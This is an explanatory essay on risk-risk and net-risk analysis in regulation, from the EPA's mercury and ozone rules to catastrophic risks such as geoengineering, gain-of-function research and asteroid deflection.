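Losing a job is probably more dangerous than paying slightly higher prices. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that when long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania lost their jobs in mass layoffs, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the following year. But Christopher Ruhm had found in 2000 that the death rate in the United States tends to fall when unemployment rises, partly because fewer people die on the roads. So the number of deaths a rule induces depends greatly on whether it closes a factory or adds a few dollars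 to everyone's bills, and a single figure for the cost per induced death doesn't account for this difference.

### Who pays and who gets paid

Part of what one family loses to compliance costs becomes income for another. If a rule requires factories to install filters, the people who make and fit the filters earn more, and by the same logic they should live longer. The economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins made this point in the 1990s, and Rascoff and Revesz repeat it.

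The objection is sound if the filter makers would otherwise have been unemployed. If they would have been building something else, the country loses whatever they would have built and is still poorer, apart from the cleaner air. Rascoff and Revesz add that strict rules sometimes lead companies to invent better technology, which recovers part of the cost, though economists dispute how often this happens.

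The number of deaths also depends heavily on who pays. Rascoff and Revesz note that Bill Gates could pay $6 million to save somebody's life without becoming any less healthy. On the Los Angeles curve, taking $100 million a year from families with incomes of $15,000 to $20,000 would cause about 20 deaths a year among the men, while taking it from families with incomes of $50,000 would cause almost none. John Graham, who had also studied income and health, told Reason that many regulatory costs fall most heavily on the poor. If he is right, that is a reason to find out who bears the cost of each rule, but not necessarily to weaken the rule, because the government could instead compensate poorer families or make richer ones pay.

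As Wiener points out, the same reasoning applies beyond safety rules, for example to a central bank that raises interest rates. Some opponents of slowing AI development make a similar claim about the economic growth that a slowdown would delay. Vanderbilt University's *Post-9/11 wars may have killed twice as many Americans at home* (2019) describes how Viscusi applied his formula to military spending. At $89 million per death, he estimated that the cost of the wars had led to 21,910 deaths in the United States. An official who counts such deaths against safety rules but ignores them when approving a war or a stadium is biased against safety rules.

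### Side effects and the use of scarce money

Wiener's distinction between deaths from a rule's cost and deaths from its side effects helps explain why OMB's critics objected to the name "risk-risk analysis". GAO thought that a real risk-risk analysis of the air contaminants rule would have asked, for example, whether workers might be hurt while installing exhaust hoods. OMB had not looked at any such danger, and its officials later agreed that the name was wrong.

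Wiener uses a morning shower to show that the harm from a rule's cost and the harm from carrying it out can move in opposite directions. A shower uses time and hot water that people could have spent on something else, possibly something healthier. People also slip in the bath, and according to the figures he cites, about 300 Americans a year die in bathtub accidents. Someone who hurries to save hot water reduces the cost but may be more likely to fall. Similarly, a company that tries to make a safety rule cheaper to follow may cut corners and injure the workers who carry it out.

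A net-risk calculation should report deaths attributed to a rule's cost separately from side effects, even though Rascoff and Revesz class both as risk tradeoffs. If OSHA had found that installing exhaust hoods would kill two workers a year, it could have looked for a safer way to install them. OMB's estimate of 22 deaths gave OSHA no specific hazard to investigate, because OMB calculated it solely by dividing the rule's cost by a constant.

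## Which side effects must be counted

The White House budget office looked for deaths that OSHA's air contaminants rule might cause, but not for extra deaths it might prevent, for example if exhaust hoods fitted to remove one chemical also removed others. In 2002 Rascoff and Revesz charged that judges, economists and officials who used risk tradeoff analysis searched for a rule's harmful side effects and almost never for its good ones, so their results leaned against regulation.

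The table shows how much this can matter. It gives yearly figures for two invented rules, each of which prevents ten deaths from its target risk.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Target deaths prevented | 10 | 10 |
| Other deaths caused | 15 | 25 |
| Other deaths prevented | 20 | 5 |
| Net lives saved, leaving out side benefits | −5 | −15 |
| Net lives saved, leaving out side harms | 30 | 15 |
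| Net lives saved, counting everything | 15 | −10 |

An analyst who leaves out only side benefits will reject rule A, which saves a net 15 lives a year, and one who leaves out only side harms will approve rule B, which causes a net ten deaths a year. An analyst who ignores all side effects will estimate that each rule saves ten lives a year. Both estimates are wrong, but this method doesn't consistently favour more or less regulation.

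Rascoff and Revesz blame the method's history. It became popular with opponents of regulation, first under President Reagan and again after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Several bills in the following years would have made agencies report the "substitution risks" of new rules, and none mentioned side benefits. Viscusi had already answered that there is nothing wrong with limiting regulation if the limits serve society. He is right, but an analyst who counts only the harmful side effects of a rule can't tell whether limiting it serves society.

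### Whether good side effects are rarer

Graham and Wiener recognised good side effects, which they called "coincident risk reductions", but expected them to be less common than bad ones. They argued that a well-organised group persuades officials to remove a danger, which then moves to people with no political influence. No similar pressure produces accidental benefits. If officials did notice such a benefit, they would ask the people who gained for political support, or trim the rule to avoid providing the benefit without getting anything in return.

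Rascoff and Revesz reply that this could at most explain risks that move to different people. It can't explain a flame retardant that endangers the same children it protects. Opposing groups also usually compete for influence. In Graham and Wiener's own example, chlorine in drinking water, the EPA had brought both industry and community leaders into the negotiations. A group that wants a rule also has a reason to prefer a version that helps other people, because those people may become allies.

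Officials often can't remove a side benefit either. For example, a power plant that switches from coal to natural gas to reduce sulphur pollution also emits about 45 per cent less carbon dioxide for the same energy.

The evidence in this reply is a list of examples, which is enough to disprove the claim that good side effects must be rarer, but not to show that they are equally common. People may also notice harms sooner. Drug companies have to report bad reactions quickly, but nobody has a similar duty to report unexpected benefits. Thalidomide left the market in 1961, and the FDA didn't approve it for a complication of leprosy until 1998.

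The evidence is better for air pollution. In *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues examined every major Clean Air Act rule the EPA issued from 1997 to 2019. In nearly half of the cases, the estimated benefits exceeded the costs only because of side benefits, mostly from reductions in fine particles.

Rascoff and Revesz propose a "mirror image" principle, under which analysts hold good and bad side effects to the same standard. If analysts exclude a benefit because it is too remote or too expensive to study, they must also exclude harms that are equally remote or expensive to study. The principle applies to supporters of regulation too. Anyone who credits a switch to natural gas with lower carbon dioxide emissions must also count the methane that leaks from wells and pipes, because methane also warms the climate.

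### The mercury rule for power plants

Mercury from burning coal settles in lakes and rivers and builds up in fish. It can damage a child's brain if the mother eats the fish during pregnancy. In 2012 President Obama's EPA limited power plants' emissions of mercury, acid gases and toxic metals. The agency put the benefits of reducing mercury at only $4 million to $6 million a year and the costs at $9.6 billion, according to *Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation*, a sceptical podcast from the Regulatory Transparency Project.

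But the equipment that removes acid gases and metals also removes sulphur dioxide and soot, so people breathe in fewer fine particles. The EPA expected this to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year, and valued the benefit at $36 billion to $89 billion. Counting it makes the rule's benefits exceed its costs by at least $26 billion a year, whereas leaving it out makes the costs exceed the benefits by about $9.6 billion. Deaths caused by the rule's cost hardly affect the result, since Viscusi's figure of $100 million per induced death gives only 96 a year.

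The mercury figure was certainly too low. It counted only the IQ points that children would otherwise lose because their families ate freshwater fish caught for sport, about 511 points in total among some 240,000 children. It left out ocean fish, heart disease and the other toxic pollutants. In 2016 Amanda Giang and Noelle Selin estimated that the mercury reductions alone would bring $147 billion in lifetime benefits by 2050, though with a very wide margin of error.

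The particle figure may have been too high. Graham, who had spent five years as head of the White House office that reviews regulations, pointed out in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008) that the EPA assumes all fine particles are equally toxic. If particles from diesel engines are more toxic than those from coal plants, the agency has overestimated the benefits of controlling coal plants. Still, even the lowest estimate would have to be nearly four times too high before the rule's costs exceeded its benefits.

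The podcast's main objection is that an agency can justify almost anything by finding a large side benefit, even if a cheaper measure would have achieved it. Suppose a rule aimed directly at particles would bring the same $36 billion benefit for $5 billion. The mercury rule would cost $4.6 billion more and, on the EPA's figures, add only a few million dollars in benefits from mercury. That is a good argument for the particle rule. But if nobody is going to adopt the particle rule, officials should still count the benefit when they compare the mercury rule with doing nothing. They should leave it out only if other rules would have removed the same particles anyway.

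### Five decisions on one rule

Under the law, the EPA was to regulate toxic pollution from power plants only if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided that it was, but didn't consider cost, and the Supreme Court ruled this unreasonable in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The government's lawyer had conceded that, on the agency's reading, regulation would be "appropriate" even if the control equipment did more damage to health than the pollution. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that reading, but the court didn't decide whether the EPA could count the benefits of reducing particle pollution. Since then, each administration has treated those benefits differently.

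| Year | Decision | Treatment of particle benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama's EPA sets the limits | Estimates them, but doesn't rely on them to justify regulating |
| 2016 | Obama's EPA reaffirms that regulation is appropriate | Relies mainly on the industry's ability to pay, with the particle benefits as a second argument |
| 2020 | Trump's EPA finds that regulation is not appropriate, but leaves the limits in place | Gives them little weight and compares the costs with the $4 million to $6 million from mercury |
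| 2023–24 | Biden's EPA reverses that finding and tightens the limits | Relies mainly on the harm from toxic pollution, with the particle benefits as further support |
| 2026 | Trump's EPA repeals the tighter limits and returns to those of 2012 | Emphasises the savings to industry |

A few weeks before the 2020 decision, the EPA and NHTSA had weakened the fuel economy standards. They defended that change partly by citing the road deaths that stricter standards would cause, which are a side effect. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because under the mirror image principle the EPA should have given side effects the same weight in both, whether full or little.

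The 2024 changes were a much closer case. They set a stricter limit on particles as a way of capturing metals such as arsenic and lead, and required plants to monitor the particles continuously (Hart-Curran, 2026, *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*). Biden's EPA expected health benefits of $300 million over ten years (van Deelen, 2026, *EPA Loosens Rules Allowing Coal Plants to Release More Mercury*), while EPA (2026) put the savings from repeal at $670 million. If the two figures cover the same years, the changes cost about twice as much as their estimated health benefits. Those benefits came from reducing particles and ozone, so counting such side effects doesn't always make a rule's benefits exceed its costs. However, the agency had assigned no dollar value to the reductions in mercury and other metals.

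### White House guidance and the EPA's change in 2026

Since 2003, American agencies have formally had to treat good and bad side effects alike. That year Graham's office issued Circular A-4, a guide to analysing regulations. Under the guide, agencies should consider important "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks", and hold both to the same standard of evidence as a rule's direct effects. Its example of each comes from fuel economy standards, which may reduce pollution from refineries but may also make light trucks less safe.

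Revesz later ran the same office, and in November 2023 he issued a revised circular that kept the equal treatment and lowered the rate at which analysts discount future benefits. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

A year later the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for gas turbines at power plants. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the agency's argument that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". ABC News (2026) reports that the EPA will still estimate the quantity of emissions. Gizmodo's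 *EPA Will No Longer Factor Health Costs Into Rules* quotes a spokesperson saying that the agency still considers health effects.

The estimates are uncertain, but the usual way to avoid false precision is to publish a range, as the EPA had often done. Its estimate for the mercury rule ran from $36 billion to $89 billion. If analysts don't know whether a rule would prevent 1,000 deaths or 5,000, leaving the deaths out of the total treats them as zero, when even the low estimate is 1,000. Reporting tonnes of emissions doesn't solve this, because tonnes can't be added to or subtracted from a total in dollars. Resources for the Future therefore expects the omission to bias the analysis towards weaker rules.

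The change also affects the main benefits of rules, not only their side benefits. The turbine rule limits nitrogen oxides, which matter largely because they form fine particles and ozone, so the EPA left out much of the benefit the rule was meant to produce. Newsday reports that the agency had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent under a Biden-era rule aimed directly at fine particles.

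Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* warns that the EPA may also leave out health benefits when it weakens other rules. These benefits are large even where clean air is only a side benefit. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will eliminate about $780 billion in air-quality benefits, in addition to harming the climate.

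The courts may not object. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, says the agency has to consider both costs and benefits, but that judges have not ruled on exactly how (Bracewell, 2026).

### Ozone and sunlight

Judges have been more willing to intervene when an agency overlooks a side harm, though they were not at first. In 1975 Shell challenged a ban on the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, arguing that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which carried the same cancer risk. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban and said that no law required officials to attack every evil at once. By the early 1990s, judges had overturned the asbestos ban and sent back a fuel economy decision, partly because the agencies had neglected side effects.

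In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to ozone. Ground-level ozone damages lungs, but it also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The law required the EPA to consider "all identifiable effects" on health. When the agency set a stricter ozone limit in 1997, however, it refused to consider this protection, arguing that the law covered only the effects that made ozone a pollutant. Judge Williams thought it "bizarre" that a health law would confine the agency to "only one half of a substance's health effects".

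The court ordered the EPA to examine the loss of protection. Rascoff and Revesz report that in 2001 the agency proposed to keep its limit because it judged the extra skin cancers and cataracts negligible compared with the benefits to people's lungs. In its final decision in January 2003, it concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to justify a weaker limit.

The economists Randall Lutter and Howard Gruenspecht complained that the EPA had developed no new estimates in the 20 months after the ruling. Their criticism was fair, because uncertainty is no better a reason to dismiss a side harm than a side benefit. But the agency was probably right about the size of the effect, because about nine-tenths of the ozone above us is in the stratosphere and the rule would reduce only some of the rest.

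The Clean Air Act's phrase "all identifiable effects" covers good side effects as well as bad ones. Rascoff and Revesz argue that the Act therefore allows the EPA to count both, and perhaps requires it to.

### Drinking water

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act are more specific. They let the EPA set a laxer limit to minimise overall risk only if the treatment needed to meet the strict limit would increase other contaminants in the water or interfere with the treatment for them. The EPA can therefore weigh one risk against another, but it can count only dangers from the water itself. An accident to a lorry that delivers treatment chemicals, for instance, wouldn't justify a laxer limit.

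Rascoff and Revesz cite a separate clause of the 1996 law, which requires the EPA to analyse any increase in health risk from complying with a limit. In the same list, Congress also required the agency to count the benefits if treatment for one contaminant removes others.

In November 2000 the water supplier for Washington, D.C., switched its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine to meet an EPA limit on by-products that may cause cancer. The change in the water's chemistry caused old pipes to release lead. In 2009 Marc Edwards and colleagues reported that the proportion of infants with high levels of lead in their blood was more than four times as high in 2001–2003 as in 2000. Since 2004 the supplier has added a phosphate that coats the pipes, so it can now limit both the by-products and the lead. The supplier could have used this risk-superior option from the start if somebody had looked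 for the side effect.

### New railways in Europe

European railway engineers use a net-risk test for whole systems. Under a principle long established in French law, a new rail system must be "globally" at least as safe as comparable existing ones, which means that one hazard may increase if others fall by at least as much. EU rules on major changes to a railway similarly allow a company to show that the result is at least as safe as a proven "reference system".

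Suppose accidents on a metro line kill four people a year, three in falls from platforms and one in a collision. A driverless line with platform doors would reduce deaths from falls to 0.5 a year, but software faults would raise collision deaths to 1.5. Total deaths would drop from four to two a year, so the new line passes a test of net risk, although it would fail a test that counted only added risk.

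The comparison usually counts only effects on the railway, so it misses deaths elsewhere. If the new line is so expensive that higher fares move a billion passenger-kilometres into cars, two or three more people a year might die on the roads, which would cancel the whole gain. The FAA decided not to require child seats on planes because of this effect.

The rule also uses existing railways as the baseline, so it becomes stricter as they become safer. That prevents a company from justifying a dangerous design by comparing it with something worse. But it can block a new line that is slightly less safe than other railways and far safer than the roads its passengers now use.

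### Why narrow agencies miss side effects

American regulators often have a similarly narrow view. Rascoff and Revesz count nine major environmental laws that the EPA carries out. Separate laws cover air, surface water, drinking water, pesticides, toxic substances and the clean-up of waste sites, and the agency's offices are divided in much the same way. An official whose job is to reduce air pollution may therefore give little thought to the sludge produced by scrubbers at coal plants. The EPA has tried to correct this by forming "clusters" of staff from different offices, with limited success.

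Officials also have little time and tend to concentrate on the problem in front of them, so they overlook good side effects as well as bad ones. An office that regulates sulphur may not consider carbon dioxide, even if its rule would reduce both.

Coordinating separate agencies is harder still, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. When Sunstein compared their standards in 1996, the EPA generally aimed to keep a person's added lifetime cancer risk between one in a million and one in 10,000, while OSHA treated a risk as significant at about one in 1,000. Suppose an EPA rule stops a factory from releasing a solvent outdoors, so more of it stays inside. The workers' cancer risk might rise to eight in 10,000, eight times the most the EPA would normally accept for the public but still too low for OSHA to act. Both agencies could follow their own standards correctly while the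 total risk rose.

### Remedies

Graham and Wiener wanted a "primary care" agency, perhaps in the White House, that would look at a problem as a whole and refer parts of it to specialists. The office that reviews regulations is the nearest existing equivalent. Rascoff and Revesz didn't trust it to be even-handed, because it had spent two decades looking for reasons to weaken rules. Graham answered that while he ran it, the office had also promoted rules that save lives, including limits on diesel exhaust. In 2001 he invented the "prompt letter" to urge agencies to consider new rules. In one of the first, he asked for food labels to show trans fats, which cause heart disease.

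Graham also argued that there is little evidence of a systematic bias against lifesaving rules. The government predicted in 1984 that airbags would save 9,000 lives a year, about three times the later estimate, but scientists were slow to realise that low levels of ozone can kill. These examples show that estimates can be wrong in either direction, but they don't answer the charge that analysts left out a whole category of benefits. Central review can correct that omission if the White House wants it to. The EPA's change in 2026 shows that a written requirement for equal treatment is not enough to ensure it.

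Court review is biased toward counting a rule's side harms over its side benefits. Under a doctrine that dates from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. If an industry group proves that the agency overlooked a side harm, the agency's lawyers can't reply that it also overlooked a larger side benefit. Saying so might even give the court another reason to reject the rule.

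Winning in court also tends to benefit industry groups more than environmental groups, because when judges strike down a new rule, the old one usually returns. An industry group that defeats a stricter rule therefore gains even if the agency later readopts it, which one study found happened after only 20 to 25 per cent of such rulings. An environmental group that challenges a new rule as too weak may win and be left with an even weaker one. Rascoff and Revesz acknowledge that this argument assumes new rules are stricter than old ones. When an administration is repealing rules, as in 2026, environmental groups have the advantage because a victory restores the stricter rule.

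Given these problems, Rascoff and Revesz rely mainly on the agencies, which they say should list good and bad side effects before issuing a rule. This is sensible because it puts the side benefits on the record before anyone sues, but it depends on the agencies wanting to find them.

A legal duty to minimise net risk would be firmer, if Congress worded it well. Sunstein proposed that agencies should ensure, as far as feasible, that a rule doesn't create new risks greater than the risk it regulates. Taken literally, that would forbid rule A in the table above, because its 15 new deaths exceed the 10 target deaths it prevents, even though it saves 15 lives overall. Graham and Wiener's proposed duty to "reduce overall risk" would allow rule A and forbid rule B. Neither duty would have settled the dispute over mercury unless it also required the EPA to count the deaths from fine particles.

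## Net-risk tests when the harm would be catastrophic

A duty to reduce overall risk is useful only if officials can estimate both the risks a regulation reduces and the risks it creates. They can usually do this, at least roughly, for car crashes and air pollution. It is much harder for pandemics, climate disasters and nuclear war, because such events are rare, could kill millions of people and may be impossible to undo.

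### Which conditions fail

The airbag and polio calculations relied on records of past harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, write that catastrophes are usually rare and that their sizes tend to have a "fat tail", meaning the worst are far larger than the rest. Suppose accidents in an industry normally kill ten people a year, but each year there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten million. The true average is about 10,000 deaths a year. Fifty years of records would probably not include such an accident, so the recorded average would be about ten. There can be no records of human extinction, because nobody would be left to keep them.

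Drug regulators also make the same kind of decision many times, so good approvals can make up for a mistaken one, but nobody can run the Earth's climate repeatedly and compare the results.

A small trial doesn't help if the trial itself could cause the catastrophe. Baum (2014) gives the first nuclear weapon test as a precedent. Physicists had to calculate beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risks*, discusses the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the planet. He argues that regulators in most fields can reduce their uncertainty before they accept a risk, but the purpose of an experiment is to go beyond what people already know. Trials can still settle parts of a problem safely. In 2022, for example, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

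The last condition is that people can correct a mistake. Sri Lanka banned endosulfan three years after farmers started relying on it, but no government can withdraw a virus that has spread around the world. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues for precaution against such dangers more because people can't learn from their mistakes than because the dangers are uncertain. That seems right, because new drugs are uncertain too, but regulators can withdraw the bad ones.

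### A loss that nobody can recover from

Suppose one technology kills 8,000 people every year, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. Each causes 8,000 expected deaths a year, so they are equally bad if we count only expected deaths.

The first technology would kill 800,000 people over a century, but people would see the deaths and could redesign or ban it. The second would probably kill nobody, but if it failed, nobody could fix it and there would be no later births. At today's rate, about 130 billion people would otherwise be born over the next thousand years. Counting them raises the second technology's expected toll from 8,000 to about 138,000 lives a year. Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything, so the weight given to extinction is partly an ethical choice. It is therefore clearer to report the chance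 of an unrecoverable loss separately from other expected deaths.

When a government takes many risks, ordinary losses average out, but the total chance of ruin keeps growing. If it accepts a 1 per cent chance of ruin 100 times, each time for some large benefit, it has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding ruin. To keep the total chance of ruin at about 1 per cent, it could accept only about a one in 10,000 chance each time. A net-risk test applied to each decision separately can therefore approve all of them, even though together they make ruin likely.

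Some writers oppose weighing such risks at all. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues for vetoing an action if it risks ruin, nobody can calculate the risk, and there are viable alternatives. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If doing nothing also risks ruin, the veto rules out every option, and somebody still has to judge which is least likely to end in disaster.

### Solar geoengineering

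Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification, would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The most discussed method is to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Radiation Modification*, proposed a framework for comparing the risks with and without geoengineering. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, listed the main effects but did not try to quantify them. Cooling would reduce deaths from heat and might act fast enough to prevent some irreversible changes. The particles used for cooling could cause acid rain and slow the recovery of the ozone layer. Countries might come into conflict over the right temperature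 or over who controls it. Governments might also make less effort to cut emissions, although Wiener and colleagues report that many studies found no such effect or the opposite.

Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) adds that nobody knows whether geoengineering could prevent climate tipping points, and that pursuing it might trigger a nuclear conflict. Climate change and geoengineering therefore both carry a risk of catastrophe.

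The main dispute is over the choice of baseline. Critics say that risk-risk analysis makes geoengineering look like the only alternative to worsening climate change. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener, in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, reply that a proper analysis also includes deeper emissions cuts, carbon removal, adaptation and combinations of these. That is a good answer in principle, but comparing two options is much easier to do and to publicise. Analysts also need to assume that governments are equally competent on both sides of the comparison. If countries are too divided to cut emissions, they may also be too divided to run a shared cooling programme for a century.

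Sudden termination further complicates the calculation. Sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a large programme stopped abruptly, the warming it had offset would return within a decade or two, leaving people, farms and wildlife little time to adapt.

The table uses invented figures for deaths from climate change over a century. In the second row, governments have relied on geoengineering and cut emissions less.

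| | No geoengineering | Programme continues | Programme stops suddenly | Break-even chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts go ahead | 100 million | 40 million | 140 million | 60% |
| Governments relax the cuts | 100 million | 60 million | 300 million | 17% |

In the first row, geoengineering reduces expected deaths unless the chance of a sudden stop is above 60 per cent. In the second row, the limit is 17 per cent. To stay within that limit over a hundred years, the chance of a sudden stop must be no more than about one in 550 each year, and few political arrangements have been that reliable.

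However, a short interruption would do little harm. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries would have months to restart a programme before temperatures rose much, and could keep spare equipment ready. The danger also depends on the method. Wiener and colleagues suggest that a giant sunshade in space might be less likely to stop than a particle programme, because it would be expensive and prestigious, but that it would take longer to replace if it failed.

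### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter viruses to learn what could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope this "gain-of-function" research will help them predict outbreaks and design vaccines. But an accident or a theft could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

The dispute grew after two teams announced in 2011 that they had made a strain of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. In October 2014, after several accidents at its government laboratories, the United States paused federal funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last while officials considered the risks and benefits, according to the government's advisory board on biosecurity (NSABB 2016).

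Experts' estimates of the danger differed by more than a millionfold. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did this work on influenza. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, replied that a dangerous escape from his own laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. His figure reflected the laboratory's special precautions, but those can hardly explain so large a difference.

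The National Institutes of Health commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to carry out an independent assessment of gain-of-function research. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) reports that his team quantified the risk of accidents, only partly quantified the risk of theft and misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. The three parts had no common unit, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits.

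Even Gryphon's accident figures were comparative, because it found records of human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would infect people. It instead estimated how much riskier a modified virus was than the natural one. Suppose a modified strain is ten times as likely to cause a pandemic. If work on the natural strain has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year, the modification adds nine in a million. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds nine in 10,000. The ratio can be used to identify which experiments need the most scrutiny, but not to decide whether any of them is worth doing.

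The assessment was also hard to check. Klotz (2015) says in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that outsiders had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he commented only on the chapter on accidents.

In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small part of this research needed extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced case-by-case review of projects. Reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same scientific question. The second question is a search for a risk-superior option, and reviewers can often answer it without knowing the absolute chance of a pandemic.

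Current policy is stricter. A presidential order in May 2025 promised new restrictions within months, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines passed without any. In the policy released on 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) states that the benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires everyone involved in a project to attest that it is outside the prohibited categories.

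Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the earlier rules relied mainly on lists, while the new ones define the dangerous work more broadly. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the new rules' vague wording will cause confusion.

The ban applies one judgement about net risk to a whole category of research, so it doesn't rely on figures that Gryphon could not produce, and scientists can't win approval with optimistic claims about future vaccines. But the ban has countervailing risks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safer facilities than take "the risk of prohibiting research"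 that helps to detect and treat illness. The policy, due to take effect in mid-November 2026, also covers only federally supported work. If some research moved to private laboratories with weaker supervision, the ban could increase the danger.

### Asteroid deflection

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who could push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Large impacts are so rare that misuse might be the greater danger. They wanted astronomers to find the threatening asteroids first, and governments to put off building systems to deflect them.

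Figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) show how demanding the comparison is. In an average century, an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide has about a one-in-6,000 chance of hitting the Earth. A deflection system that could stop nine out of ten would reduce the expected number of impacts only if the chance of somebody using it to cause one was below about one in 6,700 per century. By 2020 astronomers had found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and none on course to hit the Earth, so Ord put the chance for the next century at one in 120,000. With that estimate, the chance of misuse would have to be below about one in 133,000.

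Searching for asteroids was better than maintaining a standing deflection system. The search has shown that most of the feared danger did not exist, gives people more time to respond to any that remains, and does not give anyone a new weapon.

Defenders of deflection reply that an asteroid would make a poor weapon. Hitting the Earth takes far more precision than missing it, and other countries would have years to notice and respond. A state that could redirect an asteroid would probably already have nuclear missiles, which are faster and easier to aim. These are good reasons to think misuse is very unlikely, but they don't show that its probability is below one in 133,000.

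An honest attempt to deflect an asteroid can also be dangerous if it fails. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart noted in 2004 that a slow push would move the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface. If the push stopped halfway, the asteroid could hit a country that was originally safe. That would be a risk transfer, and the countries along the path would want a say in the decision.

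*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines how keeping nuclear explosives for use against asteroids might make nuclear war more likely, for instance by giving governments a reason not to disarm. *Scientific American* describes how a NASA report on deflection had already become an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons.

Baum found that nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent asteroids if other methods are available. Howells (2024), of the Planetary Society, likewise considers methods like DART best when there is plenty of warning and nuclear explosives best when there is little.

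Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids unusually well, but the effect of nuclear deflection on the risk of war depends on politics. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, GCRI's Baum explains that experts disagree about whether nuclear weapons make catastrophic war more or less likely, since they make wars deadlier but may also deter them. He thinks nuclear deflection would probably increase total risk, but has low confidence in that judgement. Any estimate of total risk is imprecise because the figure for war is a guess, even if the figure for asteroids is precise.

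### Several extreme risks at once

GCRI, the institute that Baum directs, names advanced AI as another such tradeoff, since it could reduce some global risks and create others. Wiener thinks that all decisions about risk involve such tradeoffs to some degree. His 2020 essay describes a "multirisk world", in which dangers are connected and acting against one affects several others.

He advises decision-makers first to *confront* all the risks that an action might affect, including those that fall on people with no voice. They should then *compare* the options by their effect on overall risk. Finally, they should *innovate* by looking for a risk-superior option instead of accepting the tradeoff. He and Graham also proposed a council of risk analysts to look ahead for new dangers.

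Wiener warns that the joint effect of several dangers may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose geoengineering would cut the chance of a climate catastrophe this century from 10 to 5 per cent, but raise the chance of a catastrophic war from 1 to 4 per cent. If the two catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one falls from 10.9 to 8.8 per cent, so geoengineering seems to pass a net-risk test.

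But the two risks may not be independent. In 2013, Baum and two colleagues described a "double catastrophe" in which a war or pandemic stops a geoengineering programme and the survivors then face rapid warming. If a climate catastrophe followed every such war, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 8.8 per cent, or lower if war already accounted for some of the 5 per cent. But people who could have recovered from either disaster alone might not recover from both.

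Wiener gives three reasons why societies neglect rare catastrophes. First, people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and they have no memory of a catastrophe that has never happened. Second, people care intensely about one identified victim but much less, per person, about millions, an effect called "mass numbing". Third, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company whose mistake would cost far more than it owns or would destroy the courts.

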